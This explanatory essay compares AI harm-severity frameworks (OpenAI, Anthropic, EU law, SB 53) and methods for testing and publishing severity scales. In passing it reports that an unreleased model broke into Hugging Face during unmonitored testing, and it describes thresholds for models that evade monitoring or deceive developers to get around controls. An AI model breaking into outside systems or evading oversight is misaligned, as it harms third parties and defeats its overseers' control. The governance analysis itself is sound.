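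The ratings also affect when OpenAI must act. As OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) explains, a High model needs adequate safeguards before release, while a Critical model needs them during development too. OpenAI tracks three categories:

| Category | High | Critical | Safeguards required at High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology and chemistry | Helps people with basic training create known threats | Helps an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or completes the work without people | Security; protection against misuse |
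| Cybersecurity | Removes bottlenecks that limit the scale of attacks | Finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without people, or plans and carries out new kinds of attack | Security; protection against misuse; protection against the model's own unwanted actions when OpenAI uses it internally on a large scale |
| AI self-improvement | Is as useful as giving every OpenAI researcher a capable mid-career assistant | Fully automates AI research | Security |

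A High rating doesn't call for the same safeguards in every category, let alone represent the same harm. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the 2025 version, points out that cybersecurity is the only category that triggers safeguards against misalignment, which is when a model acts against its developer's intentions. However, OpenAI lists a report on such safeguards as a possible response when a High model can also act for long periods without direction. The extra requirement for cybersecurity makes sense because a model that is good at hacking might bypass the controls OpenAI relies on to limit every other risk.

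The Critical ratings have more in common, because in all three categories OpenAI is supposed to halt further development until it has specified good enough safeguards. But the harms it describes are very different. A new biological threat could kill millions of people, while automated research could outpace the company's ability to oversee its own models. Both may justify a halt without being equally bad.

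### What happened when a model reached Critical

In August 2026, OpenAI found early evidence that its Astra model might warrant a Critical rating for cybersecurity. It confirmed the rating on 1 September, the first time it had given any model that rating, and OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) announced the release two days later.

The evidence for the rating was strong. Astra scored 100 per cent on a public test of turning known security flaws into working attacks. In expert-led tests, it found unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and combined them into an attack that ran commands on the computer. But these results don't show how much damage attackers would do with Astra, which also depends on how many of them get access and how fast defenders fix flaws. They also don't show whether that damage would be comparable to the harm from a model rated Critical in biology.

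OpenAI chose safeguards that suit the hazard. It initially limited Astra's most advanced cyber abilities to a small group of testers and planned to give defenders wider access later. It also trained the model to refuse harmful requests more reliably. Astra refused 91.5 per cent of a set of attempts to get around its safeguards, compared with 59 per cent for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Automated monitors check the model's reasoning and actions and can stop it. These measures may be adequate for cybersecurity, where defenders can use the same model to find and repair flaws. It is less clear that similar measures would be enough for a model that could help design a new pathogen.

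Whether OpenAI followed its own rule about halting development is debatable. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company paused one kind of training for two weeks on models it intended to release and delayed its largest planned run, but continued some smaller-scale training. OpenAI did not formally rate Astra until 1 September, when it already believed the model's safeguards were good enough for release, so it could argue that the requirement for a full halt never applied. But in 2025 the company had expected to update the framework before any model reached Critical, which would have let it set the standard before it had a particular model to release.

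OpenAI also learned that safeguards tied to levels can fail if it underestimates a model. During testing, one of its unreleased models broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Constantin reports that nobody was monitoring the model because, according to OpenAI's chief scientist, the company had underestimated what it could do. OpenAI now requires monitoring for all training and testing with tools on models at least as capable as Sol. The monitoring uses roughly 20 per cent as much computing power as the work being monitored.

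As of early December 2026, OpenAI doesn't seem to have published its promised rewrite. On 28 September, its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* described a related framework as still in progress. That framework would cover safety cases, which are structured, evidence-backed arguments that a system is safe enough. *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, describes the safeguards OpenAI uses for research, internal use and release, but doesn't set new High and Critical thresholds.

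### How persuasion lost its levels

The first version of OpenAI's framework included persuasion. The company removed it in April 2025, explaining that many of the problems need solutions from society as a whole and that the risks don't fit the framework's criteria, which include its definition of severe harm. OpenAI now handles persuasion through rules for how its models behave, restrictions on political campaigning and investigations of misuse.

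That definition counts only deaths, grave injuries and economic damage. The deceitful campaign (M) caused none of these directly, and the framework does not count damage to an election itself, so M would not qualify however many voters it deceived. If a campaign like M led to a war or an economic collapse, those consequences would count, but OpenAI would have to show a plausible path from the model to the disaster.

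In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, the blogger thezvi found the decision unconvincing. The old framework rated a model Critical for persuasion if it could convince almost anyone to act on a belief that went against their interests. Thezvi doubted that society could cope with such a model, even with warning, and added that companies need to track risks long before they become problems.

The objection is right about the extreme case, since a model that could persuade almost anyone of almost anything would probably be able to cause severe harm by OpenAI's own definition. OpenAI's reasons fit everyday persuasion better, because companies and governments can label AI-generated content and investigate influence campaigns. OpenAI could have kept the Critical threshold for persuasion and dropped the lower ones.

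### Three tiers, and none for manipulation

Manipulation returns in OpenAI's other framework, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, for legal reasons. The framework also serves as the public summary of how OpenAI follows the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice. The code names four risks that the most advanced models pose to society: weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, loss of control and harmful manipulation. Companies that sign the code agree to define measurable tiers for each risk.

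OpenAI's published summary lists three tiers each for weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. The section on manipulation has no tiers, only a statement that "this risk tier" needs more research and may change. OpenAI argues that monitoring after release may work better than testing before it, because influence campaigns depend on how people use a model. The full version may contain a tier for manipulation, but the public can't tell how capable of manipulation a model would have to be for OpenAI to hold it back.

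The existing tiers don't match each other well either. A tier 1 model for weapons offers little more than a search engine or gives minor help to experts, while a tier 1 model for cyberattacks may already give material help to real attacks that use known methods. The tiers for loss of control range from models that complete long tasks but fall short of experts to models that outperform the best experts and reliably evade monitoring. OpenAI calls most of these tiers exploratory. Tier 3 for cyberattacks describes the same abilities as the Critical rating, so Astra presumably belongs there.

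### Anthropic's separate thresholds

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has mostly given up on shared levels. It used to define "AI Safety Levels" with lists of required controls, but now uses them only to describe the safeguards on its existing models. When it changed the policy in March 2025, it explained that capability thresholds "do not naturally come grouped in discrete levels".

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 3.4, took effect in July, and Anthropic (2026) still listed it as current on 2 December. It has four thresholds:

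- A model could significantly help people with basic technical training to make and use known kinds of chemical or biological weapon with catastrophic potential.
- A model could replace the rare experts needed to develop new ones.
- A model has enough access and autonomy that it could plausibly carry out sabotage that makes a later global catastrophe much more likely.
- A model could fully automate or dramatically speed up the work of large, top research teams.

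Each threshold has its own safeguards, and Anthropic doesn't claim that the four dangers are equally severe, which a shared name could falsely suggest. As a result, readers can't easily summarise how dangerous a model is, but ranking the four dangers together would require evidence that nobody has published.

Anthropic defines a catastrophic risk by example, as an existential threat or a fundamental destabilisation of global systems. For new weapons, it means events at least as bad as the COVID-19 pandemic. This comparison is clearer than "severe scale", but people might get different answers depending on whether they compare deaths, economic damage or disruption.

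Anthropic's policy has no threshold for cyberattacks. OpenAI would rate a model with Astra's abilities Critical, but the model's hacking skills alone might not meet any of Anthropic's four thresholds. Anthropic covers concerns outside these thresholds in its usage policy and handles legal requirements, such as those in California's SB 53, in separate documents.

A company can also hold back models when no severity level requires it. Eadicicco (2026) reports in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models on 30 November so that safety and security could keep up with development. Anthropic's policy allows pauses beyond those it commits to, which gives the company flexibility but makes its decisions harder to predict.

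### Comparing the frameworks

| Domain | Google | OpenAI, *Preparedness Framework* | OpenAI, *Frontier Governance Framework* | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical weapons | One tracked and one critical level | High and Critical | Three tiers | Two thresholds |
| Cyberattacks | One critical level | High and Critical | Three tiers | None |
| Manipulation | One critical level, labelled exploratory | None since April 2025 | Named, but no tiers | None |
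| Automated AI research | Two critical levels | High and Critical | Part of loss of control | One threshold |
| Loss of control | One tracked level | Under research | Three tiers | One threshold |
| Fraud | None | None | None | None |
| Privacy | None | None | None | None |

The companies agree most about biological and chemical weapons. They disagree about whether to set levels for cyberattacks, although these are easier to test for than most other dangers.

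Independent comparisons have focused on procedures. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, finds that the policies share features such as conditions for halting development, testing schedules and ways of holding the company accountable. METR also stresses that each policy takes its own approach. Two companies can both promise to halt development at a dangerous level but set that level at very different points.

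In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the AI governance research centre GovAI welcomes the regular risk reports that Anthropic introduced in February 2026 but notes that they still rely largely on what the company says about itself. Anthropic also separated what it will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do. GovAI prefers this honesty to promises that a company wouldn't keep, but worries that competitors will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

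The Michael Dukakis Institute raises a similar concern about Astra. OpenAI set the Critical threshold and judged whether its own model had crossed it, and nobody outside the company can say how the rating compares with another developer's. The institute proposes a public registry of which systems have crossed important thresholds and the evidence for each. A registry would help people compare abilities across companies, but to compare severity across domains, it would also need estimates of the harm each ability could cause.

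### Risk classes and reporting duties in law

The EU's AI Act has its own levels, and most of them depend on what people use a system for. The Act bans some uses, puts heavy duties on "high-risk" uses, requires disclosure for others such as chatbots, and leaves most of the rest alone. General-purpose models have separate rules, which are stricter for the most capable ones.

A high-risk class can contain very different harms. A system that marks exams and one that guides a surgical robot can both be high-risk, although a mistake by the first can give a student an unfair mark and a mistake by the second can kill someone. Both systems need testing, documentation and human oversight because they are in this class, but that doesn't mean the harms they can cause are equally severe.

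The Act also puts some forms of manipulation and invasion of privacy in its top class, banned uses, while most of the frontier frameworks have no level for either. It bans deceptive techniques that seriously distort people's behaviour and cause significant harm, and it classes systems meant to influence how people vote as high-risk. Depending on how it worked, the system behind M could fall under either rule. The Act also bans some uses that invade privacy, such as collecting images of faces indiscriminately from the internet to build recognition databases.

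After something goes wrong, companies may have to report a "serious incident", a category within which the Act doesn't rank harms. The Code of Practice, however, sets different deadlines for a company's first report:

| Incident | Deadline |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of a model's weights | 5 days |
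| Death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of duties that protect fundamental rights | 15 days |

These deadlines make more sense as a guide to urgency than as a severity scale, which would rank a stolen model above a death. Authorities may be able to limit the damage from a stolen model if they learn about it quickly, but a faster report can't save someone who has already died.

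If a model covered by the code contributed to the four incidents, the 10-day deadline would apply to the two killings (V). The 15-day deadline could apply to the breach of health records (P), because data protection is a fundamental right in the EU. It would probably also apply to the fraud (F) if stolen money counts as serious harm to property. The campaign of lies to voters (M) is the least certain case, because a company would have to identify which legal duty protecting voters' rights the campaign had breached.

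California's reporting rule is much narrower. Under SB 53, a developer must report an incident if:

- someone dies or is injured because an outsider obtained or altered a model's weights;
- someone dies or is injured because the developer lost control of a model;
- a catastrophic risk, as the law defines it, leads to harm; or
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

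A model that deceived its developer in this way would be reportable even if it hurt nobody. F, P and M would not be reportable, and neither would V if the attacker had simply misused a publicly available model. The rule makes sense as an early warning of disasters, but it is a poor guide to which harms are worst.

Developers in California have 15 days to report an incident, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. New York's law allows 72 hours. The same event might be reportable in Europe but not in California, or have a different deadline in each place. OpenAI first assesses an incident's severity under its own response plan, then separately checks whether any law requires a report.

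### Should frontier scales cover fraud and privacy?

Companies work on fraud and privacy outside their levels. OpenAI reports that Astra handles requests to help with fraud more safely than Sol did, but it lists this finding among its general safety results, and its framework has no fraud threshold that would stop a release. Anthropic and Google likewise leave such harms to other policies.

A fraud capability would be unlikely to meet OpenAI's criteria. It would take more than 3,000 frauds the size of F to reach 200 billion dollars, about the smallest loss that fits the company's definition of severe harm. Even if AI made that many frauds possible, the losses would build up gradually and victims could in principle be repaid. Exposed records count only if they lead to deaths, injuries or economic damage. V also falls far below the threshold, so these scales leave out most killings as well.

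There are good arguments for keeping the scope narrow. Companies have a limited number of people who can test models and judge the results, and a long list of harms could distract them from the risk of a pandemic. Anthropic gives a similar reason for not expanding its policy to cover every legal obligation. OpenAI dropped the levels "low" and "medium" in 2025 because they played no part in its decisions. A level for fraud would be no more useful if it never changed a decision.

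Testing a model before release may also be the wrong way to prevent fraud. Almost any model that writes well can help a scammer, so the harm depends mostly on who uses it and how quickly the company, the banks and the police respond. Other laws already cover many of these harms. In the EU, for example, organisations must usually report a breach of personal data within 72 hours, whether or not AI was involved.

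The argument from measurability is weaker because companies apply it inconsistently. Anthropic admits its threshold for automated research "has proven difficult to operationalize", but it keeps revising the threshold instead of dropping it. OpenAI publishes tiers for loss of control but calls most of them exploratory. Google has an exploratory level for manipulation. If a company is worried enough about a danger, it seems to accept an imprecise level until it can write a better one.

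The difficulty of measuring manipulation doesn't explain why OpenAI has no public tier for it. The company may think the danger is smaller, or that monitoring works better. Either judgment could be right, but OpenAI could explain it and others could dispute it. An exploratory level would at least commit the company to looking for the ability to manipulate before release. Harm from fraud and privacy violations depends more on how a model is used than on a rare ability, so a public limit on the harm a released product may cause would probably do more good there than another capability threshold.

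## Testing a scale and reporting what the single level leaves out

A committee can test a finished severity scale before anyone relies on it. The tests can expose faults that are hard to spot by reading the scale, but they can't prove that its ranking of harms is right.

### Moving the anchors

The easiest test is to change one anchor slightly, rate the same incidents again and see which ones change rank. The MIT rubric puts the killings (V), the fraud (F) and the breach (P) at level 3. The breach is closest to level 4 and would reach it if the boundary fell from 1 million people to just under 900,000.

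P's level is therefore fragile, since 1 million was chosen over 900,000 only because it is a round number. V is much further from level 4, but it would drop to level 2 if level 3 began at three deaths instead of one.

Before their survey, Saeri and colleagues had six experts think aloud while using the rubric. At that point, "catastrophic" began at a loss of 10 billion dollars, but some risks from AI already do more damage than that each year, so the researchers raised the threshold to 100 billion. A loss of 50 billion dollars therefore no longer counted as catastrophic. They didn't extend level 4 to match, which explains the gap between the two levels. The researchers think that matching the anchors properly would take a separate expert survey on the scale.

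This test doesn't work for the deceitful campaign (M) because the democratic norms column has no number to change. Its verbal anchors can be tested by asking a second person to apply them.

### Having two people rate the same incidents

Suppose two raters independently sort 100 incidents into "severe" and "not severe", and each calls 10 of them severe. They agree on 88 incidents, which sounds impressive. But two people who assigned the labels at random in those proportions would agree on about 82. Cohen's kappa, a common measure of agreement, corrects for this:

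kappa = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) ÷ (1 − agreement expected by chance)

Here kappa is (0.88 − 0.82) ÷ (1 − 0.82), or 0.33, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is agreement no better than chance. The low figure is fair because the raters agreed on only 4 of the 16 incidents that at least one of them called severe.

*MHSafeEval* (2026), a test of how safely language models counsel people about mental health, reports similar figures. A language model rated the harm in 100 counselling dialogues from 1 to 5, and human annotators judged the same dialogues without seeing its ratings. The model and the annotators agreed on whether a dialogue was harmful (level 2 or above) in 78 to 87 per cent of cases, but kappa was only 0.33 to 0.39. The paper describes this as strong alignment, which seems generous. The comparison also tested only the boundary between levels 1 and 2, so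 a model that always confused level 3 with level 5 could still have got a perfect score.

Weighted kappa uses all the levels and gives partial credit when raters choose nearby levels. In *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (2026), clinicians rated how much harm wrong treatment decisions could do, on a World Health Organization scale from none to death. A second clinician independently rated 114 of the decisions, and the researchers calculated kappa with and without weights. The drawback of weighted kappa is that someone has to decide how much worse a two-level disagreement is than a one-level disagreement, which an ordinal scale doesn't specify.

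Raters may also agree about some kinds of harm and not others. In *Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation* (2026), three people labelled the intent behind conversations with AI systems. They disagreed on 43 of every 1,000 conversations about harassment and 301 of every 1,000 about non-violent crime. These labels were for intent rather than severity, but agreement on severity could easily vary in the same way, and an average over all kinds of harm would hide that variation. Three language models disagreed less often than the people did on non-violent crime, in 84 of every 1,000 conversations, though models trained on similar text may share the same mistakes.

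Researchers often ask whether a model agrees with people as well as people agree with each other. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) treats agreement between humans as the ceiling for a model, but it had only three or four human raters for each topic and calls its comparison a sanity check. MIT says its incident tracker meets this standard and that an article with the details is forthcoming. The agreement figures matter because a model can easily meet the standard when the human raters seldom agree with each other.

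The choice of incidents also affects how reliable a scale appears. When Saeri and colleagues asked experts how vulnerable different groups were to each risk, the experts reached consensus on 81 per cent of the cases they typically rated "extremely vulnerable" but only 14 per cent of those they rated "moderately vulnerable". A test containing only obvious disasters and trivial faults would therefore make a scale look more reliable than it is.

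This test is impossible with only one rater. *Incident-Data Robustness Analysis of the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications (2026)* (2026) compared an expert-voted ranking of security risks with records of real incidents. A single reviewer made the final classification of 1,200 incidents, overruling the consensus of several AI models on 553. The vote and the incidents agreed only weakly, with a kappa of 0.20 and an uncertainty range from −0.16 to 0.57. Without a second reviewer, it is hard to tell whether the experts misjudged the risks or the reviewer misread the incidents.

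### Asking which of two incidents is worse

Raters can agree perfectly even when the scale is bad. To test whether its levels match across kinds of harm, researchers can describe two incidents without giving their levels and ask people which is worse.

On the MIT rubric, a fraud that costs 150 million dollars is level 4 and an attack that kills 99 people is level 3. If 95 per cent of people think the attack is worse, either nearly all of them are mistaken or the rubric's anchors for financial loss and deaths don't match. If people split 55 to 45, the scale isn't clearly wrong, but it makes a disputed ranking look settled.

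The best pairs for this test are incidents that barely reach the same level, such as 100 deaths and a $100 million loss. If the anchors match, about half of the respondents should choose each one. If nearly everyone chooses the deaths, researchers can increase the loss until the answers split evenly, which gives the committee an exchange rate to use instead.

People who answer such questions tend to mix blame with harm, as the crime surveys showed. They might put V first because someone killed on purpose, so describing the deaths and losses as accidents would be better. Respondents also need a way to say they can't compare the two incidents, so researchers don't mistake guesses for ties.

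### Ranking with a range of weights

Committee members who can't agree on the dollar value of a death might still agree on limits, such as 1 million dollars (the MIT rubric's value at its lower boundaries) and 20 million (California's). They can then rank the incidents using every value between these limits and keep only the comparisons that never change.

Within these limits, V's two deaths are as bad as a loss of 2 to 40 million dollars. F's loss is 60 million dollars, so F is worse than V across the whole range. The order flips only if a death counts as worse than a loss of 30 million dollars. For P, reusing the invented range of 40 to 100 dollars per exposed record makes the breach as bad as a loss of 36 to 90 million dollars.

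| Pair | What decides the order | Result within the limits |
|---|---|---|
| F and V | V is worse if a death counts for more than $30 million | F is worse |
| P and F | P is worse if a record counts for more than about $67 | Not settled |
| P and V | P is worse if a record counts for more than 1/450,000 of a death | Not settled |
| M and each of the others | Nobody has a rate for a deceived voter | Not settled |

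The four incidents form six pairs, and only one pair has a settled order. The result is a partial ranking, which orders some pairs and leaves the rest open. The ranking is the same whether the open pairs are on a par, incomparable or just hard to judge.

The order of P and V is nearly settled. V is worse only if a death is valued at more than 18 million dollars and a record at less than about 44 dollars. If every combination of rates within the limits counts equally, P is worse in more than 99 per cent of them. But there is no good reason to treat them all as equally plausible, and someone who values a death at 20 million dollars and a record at 40 dollars should rank V first.

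The result also depends on the limits. If a death counted for at most 14.2 million dollars, the US Department of Transportation's figure, P would be worse than V at every value in the range. If the upper limit were 100 million, close to the rate in OpenAI's own policy, even the order of F and V would be unsettled, and no ranking would be left.

Some people will reasonably conclude from the test that the limits must be wrong if they always make a fraud worse than two killings. The limits exclude the view that no theft is as bad as a killing, and the calculation adds up losses across 40,000 people, which supporters of limited aggregation may reject. A ranking that passes the test is robust only among the views that the committee allowed.

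### What a published level hides

Most of this information disappears if an agency publishes only a level. The agency can keep it by publishing a few other things as well:

| What the level hides | What to publish |
|---|---|
| Who bears the harm | A harm profile, broken down by group |
| Whether someone's rights were violated | A separate yes-or-no finding, which can act as a veto |
| Disagreement among raters | Every rating, or at least the range |
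| Whose weights the agency used | The weights, their source and the range over which the order holds |
| One very bad result among several mild ones | A comparison by an outranking method |

A harm profile, which rates each kind of harm separately, can still hide who was harmed. *Assessing the (severity of) impacts on fundamental rights* (Malgieri and Santos, 2025) repeats an example from the Danish Institute for Human Rights in which a digital product has three bad effects, each reaching five people in every 100. This could mean that 15 people in every 100 suffer one effect each. But if the same five people suffer all three, and they are all women who campaign for human rights, the product may be part of a pattern of persecution. The total for each effect is the same in both cases, so the profile has to record how the groups overlap.

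Publishing each rater's score shows disagreement that an average hides. If three raters all give an incident a 3, the average is the same as if they had given it 1, 3 and 5, but they agree on level 3 only in the first case.

### Assessing each right separately

Some assessments keep different harms separate from the start. The *HUDERIA Methodology and Model* (2026) is non-binding guidance from the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU. Assessors who follow it consider each possible effect of an AI system on human rights, democracy and the rule of law, for each group of people affected. They judge each effect's gravity, scope and reversibility, as under the UN principles, and also its probability.

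Assessors may combine these judgments into a level of risk, but HUDERIA leaves the method to them. It suggests that a method for human rights should consider grave harm to a few people as well as slight harm to many. For democracy, it emphasizes widespread and long-lasting effects, so the number of voters deceived in M would matter.

HUDERIA also has something like a veto. An organisation may decide not to build or use a system because it is incompatible with respect for human rights, and the rest of the assessment is then unnecessary. Unlike in a weighted sum, a high score elsewhere can't compensate for this incompatibility.

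A veto of this kind requires a line between violating a right and merely affecting it. Malgieri and Santos treat a violation as a yes-or-no matter but interference as a spectrum that runs from trivial contact to a full violation. They would grade an interference as low, medium or high on several measures:

- What the law implies about how serious the breach is, including how long it lasted and whether it can be reversed.
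- How serious it seems to society, to the affected group and to the individual.
- What it changes in people's lives, such as their income, time, health or relationships.

These measures apply to every right, but the severity of an interference depends on the core meaning of that right. Malgieri and Santos write that judging severity is "not a straightforward mathematical calculation". That seems true, but it means two assessors can start from identical grades and reach different conclusions, so Malgieri and Santos's method needs the two-rater test as much as any scale does.

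Counting broken rules can't replace judgment about severity, because a single mistake can break several rules. For example, a company that doesn't tell people they can withdraw their consent may breach four provisions of EU data protection law that all serve the same purpose.

The European Court of Human Rights has called the right to life and the ban on torture the "most fundamental provisions" of its convention, but the convention doesn't rank rights. The EU's Court of Justice has held, at least for data protection, that physical injuries are not by nature more serious than psychological ones. A rule that always ranked physical harm above psychological harm would be hard to reconcile with that judgment.

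The EU's AI Act requires some organisations to assess effects on fundamental rights before they use a high-risk system. Mantelero (2024), in *The Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment (FRIA) in the AI Act*, proposes a template for these assessments that rates the impact on each right on an ordinal scale, because discrimination has no unit of measurement. Mantelero led a project in Catalonia to turn these ideas into a practical model. According to the Polytechnic University of Turin, trial cases showed that assessors could do without a long checklist. The Catalan Data Protection Authority (2025) reports that the Catalan government and the data protection authorities of Croatia and the Basque Country have adopted the model. These adoptions show that public bodies find it workable to assess each right separately, but not that doing so leads to better decisions.

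Separate scores can also hide differences between harms. FRIAct, a method described in MediaLaws' *Assessing the Impact of Artificial Intelligence Systems on Fundamental Rights* (2025), gives every right in the EU's charter its own score. Its LoanLens example rates the effect on human dignity 10 for intensity and 2 for the effort needed to put it right, then averages the two for a severity of 6. An intrusion rated 6 on both would get the same score. Freedom to conduct a business also scores 6, so a reader might conclude that the threat to it is as serious as the threat to dignity.

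An agency also can't tell from a rights assessment which incident to deal with first. P may violate the right to data protection and V the right to life, but the agency still has to decide where to send its only team of investigators. HUDERIA accepts that some organisations must set priorities, and says they should consider the relative severity and probability of the effects.

### Outranking methods

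Outranking methods rank incidents only when the case for doing so is strong enough. The best known are the ELECTRE methods, which the French mathematician Bernard Roy began developing in the 1960s. They compare incidents two at a time and treat each kind of harm roughly like a voter. In a simple version, one incident outranks another if it meets two conditions:

- It is at least as bad on kinds of harm that together carry enough of the total weight.
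- There is no kind of harm on which the other incident is worse by more than a set amount, called the veto threshold.

The hospital attack from earlier killed two people, cost 60 million dollars and exposed 900,000 records, while a fraud cost 120 million dollars and did no other harm. Suppose deaths, money and privacy each carry a third of the weight, an incident needs 60 per cent of the weight to outrank another, and the veto threshold for money is 500 million dollars. The attack is worse on deaths and privacy, which gives it two-thirds of the weight. The fraud cost 60 million dollars more, which is below the veto threshold, so the attack outranks the fraud.

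If the fraud had cost 5 billion dollars, the attack would still have two-thirds of the weight, but the veto would apply and the method would leave the two incidents unranked. This is an improvement on rules that use only the levels, because the MIT rubric gives the original fraud and the 5-billion-dollar fraud the same ratings.

This caution requires officials to choose more numbers. They need a weight and a veto threshold for each kind of harm, as well as the share of the total weight needed for one incident to outrank another. These choices are no easier to defend than an exchange rate. Since the method resembles voting, it can also rank three incidents in a circle, with A above B, B above C, and C above A.

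### How published scores change behaviour

Commensuration means expressing different things in one common measure. *Commensuration as a Social Process*, by the sociologists Espeland and Stevens (1998), analyses it as a form of power. Once officials turn differences of kind into differences of amount, authority shifts to the people who design and understand the measure, and attention shifts to whatever it counts.

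A patient whose medical records were leaked might want to talk about no longer trusting doctors. But if the severity level in the privacy column of the MIT rubric depends on whether the breach affected more than a million people, the discussion could turn to how to count them, and a database engineer could contribute more to that than the patient.

Espeland and Stevens point out that calling something incommensurable also has political consequences. People who refuse to put a number on damage to an election may be trying to stop officials from trading it against money. But the refusal can backfire, as with M, which stays at level 2 of the MIT rubric partly because its column has no numbers.

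People who read a score often can't see the choices behind it. Goodale (2023), in *Justice in the Vernacular*, discusses the anthropologist Sally Engle Merry, who argued that the indicators organisations use to monitor human rights depend on an elaborate and largely hidden process of commensuration. Similarly, someone who reads that an incident is level 3 can't see that the scale may have valued a death at a million dollars.

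People also change what they do when they know how others will score them. Sociologists call this reactivity, and Espeland and Michael Sauder discuss it in *Islands of Qualities in an Ocean of Quantification* (Ossandón, Espeland and Sauder, 2021). They studied how American law schools responded to a magazine's rankings. Some schools moved scholarship money towards applicants with high test scores, and some moved applicants with low scores into part-time courses that the rankings didn't count. Either change could raise a school's position without improving its teaching.

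The UK Ministry of Defence warns that experts who know the layout of a risk matrix may be biased, consciously or not, when they estimate severity and likelihood. An agency can reduce this bias by having raters record only facts, such as the number of deaths and the kind of data exposed, and having someone else convert those facts into levels.

Companies could still aim at the score. To stay below level 4 of the privacy column, a company could split its records into databases of 900,000 people each, so that no single breach would reach that level. Deleting the most sensitive records might protect patients better, but it would do little to lower the score.

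### The case for one number

Despite these problems, there are good reasons to publish a single level. One is that it helps readers decide quickly which reports to open first. MIT's tracker rates 1,600 incidents on at least ten kinds of harm, which makes at least 16,000 ratings, too many for an official who has to respond within a day to read.

A fixed rule also makes it harder to treat similar cases differently. If an agency promises to inspect every company responsible for a level 4 incident, journalists can check whether it did. An agency that promises only to consider all the relevant harms can ignore almost any incident and still say it kept its promise.

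Officials still weigh harms against each other when no severity number is published. An official who receives four harm profiles and can investigate only one incident will put one first. The official may in effect value a death at 5 million dollars on Monday and 50 million on Tuesday, and nobody will notice, perhaps not even the official. Oregon's commissioners likewise relied more on their own judgment after they removed the survey ratings from their list.

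This is a convincing argument for stating the weights openly, but not for publishing the level alone. An agency that has worked out a level already has most of the other information. For P, it could publish something like this (the ratings and the figure for serious harm are invented):

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Level | 3, but 4 if the boundary were slightly below 900,000 people |
| Ratings | 3, 3 and 4 |
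| Who was harmed | 900,000 patients, of whom 1,000 lost a job or their family's support |
| Rights | Violation of the right to data protection: yes |
| Compared with F | Worse if an exposed record counts for more than about $67 |

Many readers will look only at the first row, and news reports will probably quote only that. The other rows are for people with a reason to question the level, such as a patient who lost a job or a company facing an inspection. These rows can help them decide whether to challenge the boundary, the ratings or the value of a record.
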